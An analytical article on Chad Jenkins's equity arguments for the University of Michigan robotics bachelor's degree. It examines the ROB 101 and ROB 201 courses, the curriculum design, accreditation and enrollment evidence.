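# Chad Jenkins and the Design of Michigan's Robotics Degree for Equity

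## Jenkins's argument about who becomes a roboticist

Odest Chadwicke "Chad" Jenkins is an American roboticist at the University of Michigan. He works on robots that learn from demonstration. A person shows the robot a task, and software turns what the robot observed into actions it can carry out alone, so people who do not write code can teach it. Jenkins finished a doctorate at the University of Southern California in 2003, taught at Brown University from 2004 and moved to Michigan in 2015. There he led the design of the robotics major, a four-year bachelor's degree first offered in autumn 2022, and became the robotics department's first associate chair for undergraduate education. He also leads the Distributed Teaching Collaboratives, in which faculty at several universities develop a course together, teach it in parallel and publish the materials openly.

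In *Chad Jenkins named ACM Fellow*, Newman quotes Jenkins as saying that this work "has always been a team effort". *The Michigan Robotics Undergraduate Curriculum* (Jenkins, Atkins and colleagues, 2023), the degree's founding document, has a preface by Jenkins and lists eight co-authors. Among them were Jessy Grizzle, who directed Michigan's Robotics Institute from 2016 to 2022, and Leia Stirling, a professor of robotics and industrial engineering. Ella Atkins had run the institute's graduate programs, and Mark Guzdial came from computer science and engineering education research. Joanna Millunchick, then an associate dean, led the 2020–21 planning committee that developed much of the degree.

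The degree's designers gave it two priorities, equity and excellence. By equity they mean that success in the degree should depend on ability and drive, not on which high school a student attended. They also planned from the start to work with historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), which were founded before 1964 mainly to educate Black students. HBCUs are one kind of minority-serving institution (MSI), a US college or university that enrols a large share of students from minority groups.

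Planning for the major began in 2019. Michigan taught a pilot course, ROB 101 (linear algebra for first-year students, with no calculus prerequisite), in autumn 2020 and added an introductory programming course a year later. The university's regents created the robotics department in December 2021. The degree proposal went to the Michigan Association of State Universities in April 2022 and was approved in June, and the first students entered the major that autumn. In a public lecture at Indiana University in 2024, Jenkins said the program had more than 200 majors and 17 graduates. Michigan Robotics announced five new concentrations within the degree in March 2026. Jenkins argued publicly for these efforts throughout this period, most fully in an interview and an opinion article in the summer of 2020, a talk in March 2021 and another interview in March 2026.

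That case contains a claim about fairness, a claim about the supply of labour, and a claim that a more diverse profession would build better and safer machines. Any one of them could be true while the others were false, and evidence that settled one would do little to settle the others.

### Talent, opportunity and the quadruple major

Jenkins and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that "talent is equally distributed but opportunity is not." His own route into robotics shows what he means by opportunity. He got an Atari game console for Christmas in 1981 and wanted to make games for it, but he knew no engineers, had no scientists in his family and did not think he was clever enough. He tried computer science anyway. At Georgia Tech, two professors, Jessica Hodgins and Nancy Pollard, pointed out that his computer graphics work would also apply to robots. In *Understanding Robotics Research and Education*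 (Jenkins and Cunningham, 2026), he credits much of his career to mentors like them.

Most of the numbers Jenkins cites come from computer science at Michigan. In June 2020, in Michigan Engineering's *Technology that serves all*, he said Black students made up about 2% or 3% of computer science and engineering majors. In the 2024 lecture, he counted 39 Black students out of more than 2,500 in 2020 and about 50 out of more than 3,300 four years later. Both work out to roughly 1.5%, lower than his earlier estimate. Jenkins also said in 2020 that computer science graduates earned about $30,000 more than those of any other engineering major, and he called computing the path up the country's wealth ladder.

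These figures establish that few Black students reach the end of the path, but not where the others left it, or why. Some of the gap must open in schools, long before a university can do anything about it. The proposal cites no study for the premise that talent is equally distributed, and talent for robotics is hard to measure in people who have never had a chance to try it. But the design of a degree can rest on the weaker claim that some capable students do badly, or never apply, because the first year assumes preparation that only some high schools give. The proposal offers a piece of evidence for this. Teenagers interested in robotics have mostly had to learn it outside class, in leagues such as FIRST Robotics, where teams build robots to compete at set tasks. A student whose school has no team starts university behind. A direct test would compare the grades and graduation rates of robotics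 majors from well-equipped and poorly equipped schools.

Jenkins's best-known argument concerns the degree itself. When he asked Holly Yanco, a researcher in human-robot interaction, for her opinion on a new major, she asked him what the best major is for someone who wants to be a roboticist. Jenkins's answer is a quadruple major in mathematics, computer science, electrical engineering and mechanical engineering, with a minor in psychology. The joke has a serious basis, since a robot needs a body, circuits, software and the mathematics that connects them, and usually has to work near people. Nobody can learn all that in four years. Jenkins wrote in the 2023 preface that a university that tried to teach it all would end up with a one-size-fits-all degree in which "survival of the fittest becomes the norm".

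The students most likely to complete such a degree are those who arrive with the most mathematics and programming, so its course requirements are also a question of fairness. The existing alternative at Michigan was an engineering bachelor's degree followed by a master's in robotics, which took six years in all because the essential courses came only in the final undergraduate year or later. Some families can pay for the two extra years more easily than others.

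The quadruple major was an exaggeration as a description of American universities in 2019. Worcester Polytechnic Institute had offered a robotics engineering degree since 2007, and Jenkins and his colleagues list several more in Michigan alone. Their complaint applies better to the large research universities, where robotics was mostly a graduate subject. Their remedy also gives up some depth. Thermodynamics is at the core of mechanical engineering and discrete mathematics is at the core of computer science, but both are electives in the robotics major. An employer who wants a specialist in either field might reasonably prefer the older degrees. Jenkins replies that a bachelor's degree should teach people to think like roboticists and prepare them to keep learning. In November 2026, he still started from Yanco's question in *Defining the Discipline of Robotics for Excellence and Equity* (Jenkins,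 2026).

### "People and ideas"

Jenkins puts a lot of effort into undergraduates, even though he is a research professor and grants and publications count for more than teaching at a research university. He reasons that universities produce "people and ideas", while companies produce products and profit. An undergraduate major defines what a discipline considers its central knowledge and trains the people who will later extend that knowledge.

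In the 2024 lecture, Jenkins described how students become professors. A professor earns students' trust in a course by showing them how to do something they could not do before. Some of them then join the professor's laboratory to work on problems with no known answers. They go on to graduate school, and some become professors and teach the next group. Students who drop out of the first course are missing from every later stage. On this account, introductory classes largely determine who enters a discipline, whatever its hiring committees do later.

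The argument is persuasive about students who are already on campus, but it applies less to those who never get there. Michigan admits engineering students to the college rather than to a department, so the robotics faculty can influence who chooses the major and who finishes it, but not who enters the university. This is one reason Jenkins wants to share courses with other institutions, HBCUs among them, whose students he would like to recruit for graduate study.

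He also thinks professors have the wrong incentives. In 2020 he said that they have to choose between chasing grants and helping students who are falling behind, and that those who choose the students "take a hit to their career". Minority faculty do more than their share of that work. In Indiana in 2024, he blamed similar incentives for the low standing of ethics and professionalism in technical courses. He said most of his colleagues will not treat these subjects as important until funding agencies and promotion committees judge professors on teaching them.

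### The shortage of roboticists

The 2022 proposal also makes a commercial case, drawing on published research and a market study the planning committee had commissioned to argue that industry could not find enough people. Citing the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it says demand for qualified robotics professionals grew by more than 13% in 2018. It also says that up to 80% of American industrial employers had trouble filling highly skilled technical jobs, and it forecasts that the world market for industrial and service robots would grow by over 20% a year, to nearly $210 billion by 2025. Michigan Engineering's *Diversifying robotics with a one-of-a-kind collaborative teaching model* (2024) likewise says that robotics and AI programs cannot turn out engineers fast enough to fill the jobs with American workers.

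This is weak evidence of a shortage. Market size measures sales of machines, which can rise without a matching rise in jobs for new graduates. The employers' figure covers computer vision, artificial intelligence and motion control as well as robotics, and a company that struggles to fill a post may be offering too little pay. It also matters that the people who commissioned the study wanted to open a department. Better evidence would be what robotics graduates earn, and how soon they find work in the field, compared with mechanical engineering or computer science graduates from the same university.

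When someone in the Indiana audience asked where robots are needed most and how many, Jenkins first said as many as anyone can make, then said that he did not know and that the question was one for an economist. He has also worried publicly about automation displacing workers. He said that driving of one kind or another is the most common job in the country, and asked where those people would go if machines took it over. In the 2020 interview he said that Black people's uncompensated labour built the American economy, and that engineers were now building an automated workforce whose benefits might again fail to reach Black people.

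Employers are also changing what they want from a roboticist. In his autumn 2026 course, Jenkins was trying out "mutation assessments", his term for tests of whether students understand projects that AI agents have coded for them. Hiring figures from 2018 are weak evidence about a job in which software writes much of the code.

Even if the shortage is real, a university could meet it by admitting more students of the kind it already has. Labour demand is a reason to expand robotics education, but it is a reason to open the field to new groups only if those groups include capable people whom the present system misses. The labour argument therefore depends on the fairness argument, which would hold even if there were no demand for roboticists.

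### Who builds AI and who pays for its mistakes

Minneapolis police killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Two weeks later, a group of Black computer scientists published Black in Computing's *An Open Letter & Call to Action to the Computing Community* (2020), with Jenkins as the fourth signer. They described campus police and colleagues harassing Black students in computer labs, being the only Black professor in a department and so being asked to do its diversity work, and software that labels Black people as animals or criminals. They said algorithms were carrying segregation into housing, lending, admissions and hiring.

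In the interview that month, Jenkins said that AI was already used in policing, mortgages, hiring and cancer screening, and that it came from small, closed communities of technologists who did not resemble the society they were building for. He blamed this for biased results. One of his examples was Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used data harvested from Facebook users. Jenkins argued that somebody would have objected if more women and minorities had been present when Facebook designed its rules for outside apps. His other example was facial recognition, which is often less accurate on darker skin. In March 2021 he devoted a talk, "That Ain't Right: AI Mistakes and Black Lives", to who will be harmed when AI systems err or people misuse them; Robohub's *Chad Jenkins' talk* (2021) gives the abstract.

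Jenkins returns most often to the case of Robert Williams. Detroit police ran grainy security camera footage through a facial recognition system, which returned Williams as a match. They arrested him in January 2020 based on that match alone and held him for 30 hours. He had been somewhere else at the time of the crime.

The Williams case is good evidence that AI's errors can harm people who have little say in its design, but much weaker evidence that a more diverse team would have prevented this error. In 2024 Jenkins himself attributed the problem to nobody being able to tell when the network would fail, since even a system that is right 99% of the time is dangerous if its users cannot recognise the other 1%. The police also treated a guess as proof. Better testing and a rule against arrests based on a match alone would address both problems, whoever wrote the software. Jenkins's own laboratory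 handles unreliable networks by technical means. A neural network makes a first guess about what the robot is looking at, and a statistical method then checks and refines the guess, so that the researchers can trace and correct errors.

The open letter raises another difficulty for the argument. Its signers wrote that others were using algorithms "we develop" to deepen inequality. Black computer scientists had helped develop some of these technologies and still could not control how they were used. Ownership and funding matter too. Asked in Indiana what would stop companies from misusing robots, Jenkins said that he had no safeguards to offer, and that most of the money for research like his comes from corporations and the Department of Defense.

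None of this refutes Jenkins, and an engineer would plausibly think to test a system on darker faces sooner than a colleague would if it misidentified the engineer's own relatives. To show that this changes what gets built, researchers would have to compare the products of more and less diverse teams that had similar data, budgets and deadlines. Jenkins's three examples are single cases, and in the Facebook one he has to imagine the alternative.

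The robotics major also relies on a second mechanism that doesn't depend on who the students are. Early in the degree, they all take ROB 204, a course on designing robots with and for the people who will use them, instead of a short ethics course at the end. Jenkins told Cunningham that he is "an amateur ethicist at best" and would rather work with people who know the subject. If the course succeeds, a roboticist from any background will ask who might be hurt, and whether it succeeds is easier to test than the effect of a team's make-up.

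### Civil rights law and research money

In *Before we put $100 billion into AI*, a VentureBeat opinion article of August 2020, Jenkins proposed that any laboratory or degree program that failed to provide equal opportunity should lose its eligibility for federal funds. This went further than the open letter, which calls for organisations that receive public money to comply with existing civil rights statutes but does not mention cutting off research grants. Congress was then considering bills to spend up to $100 billion on AI and quantum computing. The bills mentioned ethics, fairness and transparency, but Jenkins thought these terms too vague and preferred "equal opportunity", which has a history in law. He would have denied funding to researchers who had received millions in public money and never successfully mentored a Black student, among others. He suggested that an independent agency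 enforce the rule, because he thought scientists reviewing one another's grants were too much like police policing the police. The abstract of the 2021 talk repeats the call for enforcement.

This standard is stricter than the one in the degree proposal, where equity means that a student's schooling should not decide the result. In the opinion article, Jenkins judges departments by how many Black students they graduate. These counts are easy to collect, but they can mislead when applied to a single laboratory. If 1.5% of the available students are Black, as at Michigan, a professor who picks ten at random has an 86% chance of picking no Black students. For a professor who picks a hundred over a career, the chance is still about 22%. The measure is fairer for whole departments. A department can still answer that it had few Black applicants, but Jenkins would say that it should be working to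 change that.

The law is a bigger obstacle. Jenkins relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination in federally funded programs. He read it as requiring equitable outcomes, though he said in the article that he was neither a lawyer nor a civil servant. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), however, the Supreme Court took the statute itself to forbid only intentional discrimination. It also barred private lawsuits over unequal effects, which left federal agencies to enforce their own regulations against them. In 2023 the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, so a university could not lawfully meet a target for Black graduates by preferring Black applicants.

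Politics has also turned against him since then. *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate*, a Tech Policy Press opinion piece about hiring, describes how two federal agencies took down their guidance on AI discrimination at work soon after the Trump administration took office. An administration with those priorities is unlikely to withhold grants from computer science departments for having too few Black students.

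Jenkins still has the same aim. When he joined the board of the nonprofit Black in AI (2026) in May, he said that AI has to work well for everyone if it is to work well for anyone. In the March 2026 interview, he said that AI's biggest problem is the inability to tell when it is wrong, and that this is more serious in robots because they are strong enough to injure people. He also thought the research community was becoming more diverse than it was when he started out. He ended by calling for public investment in science, modeled on the spending that followed the Second World War, and in "a diverse and excellent body of scholars". He did not repeat the demand that laboratories without equal opportunity should lose their grants.

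## Robotics 101: linear algebra before calculus

An American engineering degree usually begins with three or four terms of calculus, the mathematics of rates of change and accumulated totals. Some students complete part of it in high school through Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which can earn university credit. But Stanford researchers found that many high-poverty public schools with large numbers of Black and Hispanic students offer no AP courses, and that mathematics there often stops at algebra, as Apte reported in *Solving for Equity*, a 2021 article in the engineering education magazine *ASEE Prism*. Black students earned 4.3% of US engineering bachelor's degrees in 2019, down from 5.6% in 2000. Calculus may help explain why both figures are so low, but it cannot explain the fall by itself, since engineering degrees also began with calculus in 2000.

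Richard Tapia, who has taught mathematics at Rice University for five decades, told Apte that poor preparation "at all levels" is the worst enemy of underrepresented minorities. He worries that elite universities mistake poor preparation for a lack of talent. Even a student who finished top of the class at a poorly resourced school may not realise how far behind they are until they arrive on campus.

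Jenkins took a mathematics degree alongside computer science because an adviser told him he would need it for graduate school. He doubts that every student will find mentors like the ones who helped him. He also thinks the usual order of courses is out of date. Calculus suited the mechanical systems of the space race, but robots and AI programs rely largely on linear algebra, which engineering students often don't study until their third year. So he proposed a first-term course, ROB 101, with high school algebra as its only prerequisite, and Jessy Grizzle wrote the textbook. Tapia's remark about preparation at all levels still applies, because a student with weak algebra will also start ROB 101 behind.

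### A line through three points

Linear algebra deals with equations in which each unknown is multiplied by a fixed number and the results are added up. High school students solve two of these at a time, such as x + y = 5 and x − y = 1. Linear algebra extends the method to thousands of equations by arranging the numbers in grids (matrices) and the unknowns in lists (vectors). The arithmetic is still multiplication and addition, so students can learn it without knowing calculus.

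Suppose a robot rolls down a corridor at a steady speed. Its sensor puts it at 1.1 metres at the start, 2.8 metres after one second and 5.1 metres after two. Call its true starting position a and its speed b. The readings give three equations:

a = 1.1

a + b = 2.8

a + 2b = 5.1

No values of a and b satisfy all three, because the sensor makes small errors. The method of least squares picks the values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. To find them, first add up the three equations. Then multiply each equation by its own coefficient of b (0, 1 and 2) and add up the results. That leaves two equations:

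3a + 3b = 9

3a + 5b = 13

Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 2, so a = 1. The fitted line puts the robot at 1, 3 and 5 metres. The readings differ from these positions by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, and the squares of these errors add up to 0.06.

Many textbooks justify this recipe with calculus, but Pythagoras's theorem is enough. The three errors can be drawn as an arrow in three-dimensional space. The recipe makes that arrow perpendicular to any change in the predictions that comes from changing a or b. The original errors and the change are then the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new errors are the longest side, so changing the line can only increase the sum of squared errors. If the line moves up by 0.1 metres, for example, the errors become 0, −0.3 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.09, which is the original 0.06 plus 0.03 for the move.

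In matrix notation, the method is to solve AᵀAx = Aᵀy, where A holds the coefficients, x the unknowns and y the readings, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. A million readings would give A a million rows, but there would still be only two equations to solve.

Students reach least squares in the eighth of thirteen chapters, according to the course outline in *Calculus for the Modern Engineer* (Grizzle, 2025). Later they learn a little calculus in numerical form. They estimate a slope by evaluating a function at two nearby points and dividing the change in its value by the distance between the points, then use such slopes to solve nonlinear equations and find minimum values.

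### Maps, climate data and a Segway

Students apply these methods in three projects. In the first, they build a three-dimensional map of part of the Michigan campus from scans taken by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Cassie took the scans with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Each scan is a set of points located relative to the sensor, and students use matrices to convert those points to map coordinates. In two dimensions, for example, a matrix of four numbers can rotate the point (2, 1) by a quarter turn to (−1, 2), and the same matrix rotates any other point by the same angle.

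The regression project applies the method from the corridor example to a large climate dataset from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Students fit models to the data and use them to make predictions.

For the last project, students balance a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over unless its motor keeps correcting it. The model is planar, so the vehicle can only roll forwards and backwards and tip. Students describe its motion in short time steps, which gives linear equations that link each motor command to the vehicle's later position and tilt. They then use model predictive control, in which a program plans several commands ahead, carries out the first and plans again. This time there are more unknowns than equations, so many plans would work, and least squares gives the one that uses the least total effort.

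Weekly homework includes pencil-and-paper exercises with a few variables and programming problems with hundreds. Students write the programs in Julia, a free language that runs in a web browser, so they don't need a powerful laptop or a licence for MATLAB, commercial software common in engineering courses. The course assumes no programming experience. The textbook, homework, code and recorded lectures are free online, and students at several HBCUs have taken the course. Undergraduate assistants hold office hours from eight until midnight on the three evenings before any assignment is due. In autumn 2022, attendance at lectures and labs was optional and recordings were posted the same day (Michigan Robotics, 2022), which would help a student with a job or a long commute.

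### The calculus that remains

Michigan's robotics degree still requires calculus, despite the heading "Breaking the AP Calculus Hold in STEM" on a 2021 poster about ROB 101 from the university's Center for Research on Learning and Teaching (CRLT). Under the 2022 proposal by Jenkins and colleagues, robotics majors take Calculus I, Calculus II, a third course in either multivariable calculus or differential equations, and two terms of calculus-based physics. In the sample schedule, they take ROB 101 in the first term and calculus in each of the next three.

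A student with the right AP credits can still skip the first two calculus courses, which are worth eight credits, and may also be able to declare the major sooner. Students must pass introductory calculus and a calculus-based physics course before declaring robotics, and the sample schedule puts that physics course in the fourth term. Most Michigan engineering students declare in their second or third term.

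Calculus can also be an indirect requirement. Michigan Robotics' *Winter 2026 Course List* lists linear algebra as required for ROB 310, a course on sensors and signals, and calculus as only recommended. But students must first pass one of two circuits courses, and both have calculus prerequisites, according to Michigan Robotics' *ROB 201 Calculus for the Modern Engineer*.

ROB 101 therefore postpones the calculus barrier without removing it, but the delay could still help. A student who struggles with calculus in the first term may give up on engineering before seeing any. A student who starts with ROB 101 will already have programmed a map and a balancing vehicle, and will have some idea what calculus is for. Grizzle told Apte that he wanted lots of people to feel "I'm ready for this." Jenkins acknowledged that linear algebra alone would not support these students, and Michigan also runs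 a six-week summer program to help some incoming science and engineering students settle in. Nobody has published ROB 101 students' calculus grades, which are needed to check whether they do better in the subject.

### Three calculus courses in one term

Grizzle later redesigned how calculus is taught. In autumn 2024 he piloted Calculus for the Modern Engineer, now ROB 201, which covers the essentials of Calculus I, Calculus II and differential equations in a single four-credit term. He starts with integration, the adding up of many thin slices, because students already understand sums. Limits, derivatives and differential equations follow. He leaves out infinite series and multivariable integration, and students use Julia and other software for most of the heavy algebra.

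Students apply the mathematics in three projects here too. They first reconstruct a drone's path by adding up its measured acceleration to get speed, then adding up speed to get position. Small sensor errors grow quickly, so students also learn to correct for them. If the sensor reads 0.1 metres per second squared too high, the calculated position will be off by five metres after ten seconds. Later they optimise the motion of a platform diver and stabilise a robot that balances on a basketball.

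For the pilot, Michigan Robotics required ROB 101 and accepted no other linear algebra course, because students needed to have solved large problems in Julia. However, Grizzle describes a first-term business student who joined without ROB 101 but had AP calculus and some high school programming. The student struggled with Julia at first but was later near the top of the class. By autumn 2025, the department also accepted two linear algebra courses from the mathematics department, according to Michigan Robotics' *Fall 2025 Course List* (2025).

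The three projects replaced timed exams, which Grizzle wrote often produce median scores below 40% in traditional calculus courses. For the second offering, he planned to bring back a short timed final worth 10% of the grade, partly because of complaints about ROB 101. Some ROB 101 students had told computer science advisers that the course felt "content free". Grizzle's teaching assistants thought this meant that students felt they could finish the course without fully engaging with the material, and Grizzle wrote that this possibility "needs to be investigated". In an anonymous evaluation of ROB 201, a student who had also taken ROB 101 complained that both courses supplied too much starter code, and said that they could not reproduce any of the ROB 101 code on their own. If these students are right, grades in ROB 101 may be a poor measure of what students have learned.

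Students liked the ROB 201 pilot, and the 20 who filled in the final evaluation gave it a median rating of 4.8 out of 5. A senior mathematics colleague had feared a "trainwreck" because the course was so compressed and students' preparation varied so much. The evaluations do not disprove this, although Grizzle thinks they do, because few of the students were new to calculus. *WIP* (Grizzle, 2025), a conference paper on the same pilot, reports that 18 of the 24 had already completed Calculus I and II, five had credit for Calculus I, and one had no college calculus credit.

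ROB 201 could do more than ROB 101 to shrink the AP advantage, since a student starting without calculus would need one term to cover what now takes three. But robotics majors who take it must still earn eight more credits in mathematics, and Calculus I and II can count toward those if students took them beforehand. ROB 201 is also riskier for students unsure about robotics. In 2025–26, some robotics students had to petition to substitute it for the standard sequence, and the department told students in other majors to check with their own advisers.

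### Evidence on ROB 101

ROB 101 won a Provost's Teaching Innovation Prize in 2021. According to Michigan Robotics' *ROB 101 Computational Linear Algebra*, the criteria included a significant impact on student learning and retention. But the pilot had ended only in December 2020, so the judges could have known little about how its students would do later in their degrees.

CRLT's poster about the prize quotes several students who enjoyed applying mathematics to real data. One was using the math on a guide robot for the university's art museum. Maria Fields, the student in Apte's article, said the course sparked her interest in robotics and that she could imagine a career in it. Her high school offered no AP classes, which makes her the kind of student Jenkins had in mind, but the school was private and she had already joined a FIRST Robotics team. Nobody presented these comments as representative.

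Grizzle also reports that about 98% of students still enrolled after the third week finish the course. Extensive help or an easy course would each produce a high completion rate, so the figure doesn't show whether the "content free" complaint is fair.

The best evidence comes from an internal assessment, presented in 2026, in which Michigan Robotics and the university's teaching center compared ROB 101 students with students who had taken MATH 214, a conventional linear algebra course. The ROB 101 students reached machine learning courses earlier. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' grades in computer vision and machine learning. Michigan Robotics also mentions more equitable grades and higher retention in the engineering college, but gives no figures for either in its summary.

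These results suggest that ROB 101 has substance, since its former students seem to cope in demanding courses. They are less informative about equity. Students chose which linear algebra course to take, and those who chose ROB 101 may have been keener on programming from the start. The grade comparison also covers only students who reached the advanced courses, and in a small group a real difference could fail to reach statistical significance.

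No one has published a controlled comparison of ROB 101 with a conventional course. Other universities taught linear algebra early before Michigan did, but none of the earlier reforms Grizzle reviews put it before calculus. The closest precedent he discusses is Calculus in Context, a 1995 course from five Massachusetts institutions that replaced much hand calculation with computing. When the University of Redlands tried it, faculty saw that students understood limits and derivatives better. But they partly returned to the traditional courses because the materials were unpolished, assumed knowledge students lacked, and did not connect well with later calculus.

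Michigan could easily run a much better test. ROB 101 has a waitlist, so the department could give out the last places by lottery and compare the students who got in with those who did not. The most important results would be calculus and physics grades and the share of students still in engineering two years later, broken down by whether their high schools had offered AP calculus.

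## The robotics major launched in 2022

*New U-M Undergraduate Robotics Program launches* (Ingram, 2022) called the degree "inclusive-by-design" when it opened in autumn 2022. Jenkins and colleagues meant the whole curriculum to serve equity, but their proposal explained the connection for only some requirements.

### From the first term to declaring the major

Suppose a student called Maya arrives at Michigan never having built a robot or written a program. She has joined the engineering college and does not have to choose a major yet. If she follows the proposal's sample schedule, her first term includes ROB 101 and a design course, ROB 103, in which teams build a mobile robot inspired by warehouse robots. She learns to use a 3D printer and a laser cutter, programs the robot's controls and writes a report, and the term ends with a friendly competition. Maya gets credit in her first few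 months for experience that students who were on a FIRST team at school probably already have.

In the second term, a student learns to program with robots in ROB 102, starts calculus and takes ROB 204. She could also reach ROB 204 without having worked with a robot, because the department accepts the engineering college's general courses in design, programming and linear algebra instead of its own. Students who take the robotics versions also lose nothing if they choose another engineering major. This flexibility matters for people whose schools had no robotics team, since they may not consider the subject until after a year at university.

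Maya needs a grade average of 2.0, a C, to declare the major. Jenkins and his co-authors gave no reason for this threshold, but a competitive cut-off would favour students who had already covered the first-year material at school. A 2.0 average is also enough to graduate.

In 2022, the courses required to declare the major included ROB 204 and the fourth-term physics course, so Maya could not have declared until the end of her second year. The department later shortened the list. Under Michigan Robotics' *Core requirements and policies in robotics*, a chemistry lecture course can now replace physics, students need only one of the design and programming courses, and ROB 204 is no longer required to declare. If Maya takes chemistry in her first year, she can declare after two terms.

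Students now need at least a C in every listed course. Under the 2022 rules, a B in programming could make up for a D in calculus. Now a student who gets a D in calculus has to repeat it, which is most likely to happen to students with weak school mathematics.

### ROB 204 and the people who use robots

Students in ROB 204, Human-Robot Systems, learn how people's abilities and behaviour should shape a robot's design, how to judge whether a robot is usable and what ethical problems it might raise. They also practise technical writing. One student in an early class presented a project on healthcare and companion robots.

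Jenkins told Cunningham that the course is about "how to work with people to design robots for people." Students begin by talking to the people who will use a robot or live with its effects. They design something as a team, then work out how to test it and what harm it could do. They also learn that the most advanced solution may be the wrong one. For example, if nurses spend too much time fetching supplies, moving the supply cupboard might help more than buying a delivery robot.

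Jenkins wants students to learn this early because he thinks computer science made a mistake that robotics could repeat. In Jenkins and Cunningham, he says people developed computing technology without thinking about security or privacy. Computer science programs often leave such questions until the final year. In the robotics major, students should already be asking who a robot is for when they write their first particle filter, a program that estimates a robot's position by checking many guesses against its sensor readings. He admits that it "can be an uphill climb" to get engineers to appreciate the human side of their work.

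The early start may also help students like Maya. Robotics leagues set the task in advance, so a student with years of competition experience may have had little practice finding out what people need.

Jenkins puts ROB 204 in the third semester, while the 2022 sample schedule has it in the second. The usual timing seems to have changed since then. According to Michigan Robotics' *Undergraduate Advising*, most students now take ROB 204 in their third semester, after the courses they need to declare the major. Taking it in the second semester made more sense when it was one of those courses. Waiting gives students more time to prepare but delays the upper-level classes that require it.

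### Three core courses out of five

Robotics majors take at least three of five core courses, which fall into three areas:

| Area | Courses |
|---|---|
| Hardware | ROB 310 (sensors and circuits), ROB 311 (building robots and making them move) |
| Computing | ROB 320 (software for planning and controlling a robot's movements), ROB 330 (mapping and navigation) |
| Human-robot interaction | ROB 340 (measuring how well people and robots work together) |

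The idea came partly from "threads", a way of organising a computer science degree that Mark Guzdial had helped devise. Jenkins and his co-authors also required majors to cover at least two of the three areas, but any three courses meet this requirement because no area has more than two. Only four of the ten possible combinations cover all three areas. Another four leave out ROB 340, so many students could graduate with no core course in human-robot interaction beyond ROB 204.

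The choice serves equity by letting students build on their strengths. Someone who struggles with circuits can concentrate on software, which a quadruple major would not allow. But everyone must take one course each in data structures, probability, electronics and mechanics. Other departments run most of these courses, so the robotics faculty cannot redesign them for students with less preparation. The department has since added its own mechanics option, ROB 215.

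Time may be a bigger problem than difficulty. In the preface, Jenkins promoted a "Robotics Super Semester" of three linked courses on sensing, reasoning and acting. By 2026, the department recommended no more than two core courses a term because students had found the projects so time-consuming. Students with paid jobs have less time to troubleshoot their robots.

In their final year, students take a technical communication course that includes a fairly simple project for a client, then a capstone in which teams work on harder problems for industry or faculty. Students with engineers in the family may already know something about how such projects run. Maya might not, and doing two projects gives her room to learn. Michigan Robotics observes that students tend to ask for less training in technical communication before they graduate and much more afterwards.

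The proposal called isolation one of the largest factors preventing diversity, and good advising was meant to reduce it. Advisers would discuss possible careers with each student, then help them find a route through the degree, building small communities within a large program. By 2026 the department had two undergraduate advisers, or one for about every 90 majors, plus short drop-in sessions, regular tea gatherings and a student council. These could all help, but isolation also depends on how many students share a background. If Black students were as rare in robotics as in computer science at Michigan, there would be only two or three among 175 majors.

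### The decision not to seek accreditation

ABET is the main body that accredits engineering degrees in the United States. Jenkins and his co-authors decided not to seek its approval "at the present time". They argued that robotics was changing quickly and that accreditation could slow its growth. They thought ABET accreditation was better suited to degrees in robotics engineering or mechatronics, which extend older branches of engineering, than to one meant to define a new discipline.

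They were right that a new program benefits from being able to change its courses quickly, as this one has. But accreditation might not have constrained them much. The university's Dearborn campus has an accredited robotics degree, and UM-Dearborn's *Robotics Engineering, BSE* lists general engineering criteria but none specific to robotics. Those criteria require 30 credits of mathematics and basic science, which Michigan's robotics majors take anyway. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's robotics engineering program, which helped inspire Michigan's, is also accredited by ABET, according to WPI's *ABET Accreditation*.

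The case for accreditation is partly about careers. The University of Hartford's *Robotics Engineering Program Receives ABET Accreditation* (2025) says people must graduate from an accredited school to become licensed or to work for multinational corporations. The claim about corporations is wrong, since Michigan's robotics graduates have gone to Ford, Bosch and Amazon. Licensing is a more serious concern because state boards usually want an accredited degree, although some accept extra years of experience instead. Most robotics jobs do not need a licence, but a graduate who later moves into work that requires one could face a delay.

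A student with engineers in the family is more likely to ask about accreditation before choosing a major. Michigan Robotics' guide for prospective students, *Why robotics?*, defends the rigour of the courses but does not discuss accreditation.

Accreditation also brings some public reporting. The University of Detroit Mercy's *Program Objectives and Outcomes* cites an ABET rule as the reason it publishes yearly enrolment figures. It also explains that a program must have graduates before ABET can accredit it. Michigan's program therefore could not have been accredited when it launched in 2022. The program has graduates now, and the reasons for waiting are weaker than they were then.

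### 435 students planned, 175 enrolled

The proposal projected 435 robotics undergraduates once the program reached a steady size. The projection came from market research in which up to 40% of current students who responded were interested in a robotics major or minor. Jenkins and his co-authors assumed that 10% of each new engineering class would choose the major, that nobody would leave or transfer in, and that everyone would finish in four years. They called this a low estimate.

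In 2026, Michigan Robotics reported more than 175 majors. The projection included first-year students, most of whom have not declared a major. Without them, it would be about 326, and 175 is a little over half of that. The University of Michigan's *Enrollment Headcounts by Degree Level & School / College* (2025) lists 7,465 engineering undergraduates for autumn 2025, so about 2.3% of them are robotics majors.

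There is also little sign of growth, since Jenkins had already counted more than 200 majors in 2024. The difference may come from who is counted as a major, because Michigan Robotics' *Robotics Undergraduate Program* mentions "200+ undergraduate students" alongside the 175 who have declared.

The survey probably exaggerated demand. Students could express interest without committing to the major, and some may have wanted a minor, which Michigan Robotics still did not offer in 2024. The shortfall had one benefit for equity, because with so few students in the major, there was little reason to turn anyone away. The people who proposed the major had worried that they might need to limit enrollment, and had wanted any limit to be fair.

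Two students graduated in the first year, and 74 had graduated by spring 2025, according to Michigan Robotics' *Careers & Outcomes*. The 2026 total of 77 alumni is probably out of date, since it would mean that only three more people graduated in the following year. The department lists employers and graduate schools but has no salary figures for the major, so there is no way yet to compare its graduates' pay with that of other Michigan engineers.

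The department's public figures do not break down majors or graduates by sex, race or family income. College Factual's *Graduate Robotics Engineering Programs at University of Michigan-Ann Arbor* counts 14 robotics bachelor's degrees in its latest year of data but breaks down only the graduate degrees. Of 98 master's degrees, 84% went to men and two to Black students. These figures are a poor guide to the undergraduates because 59 of the master's graduates came from abroad.

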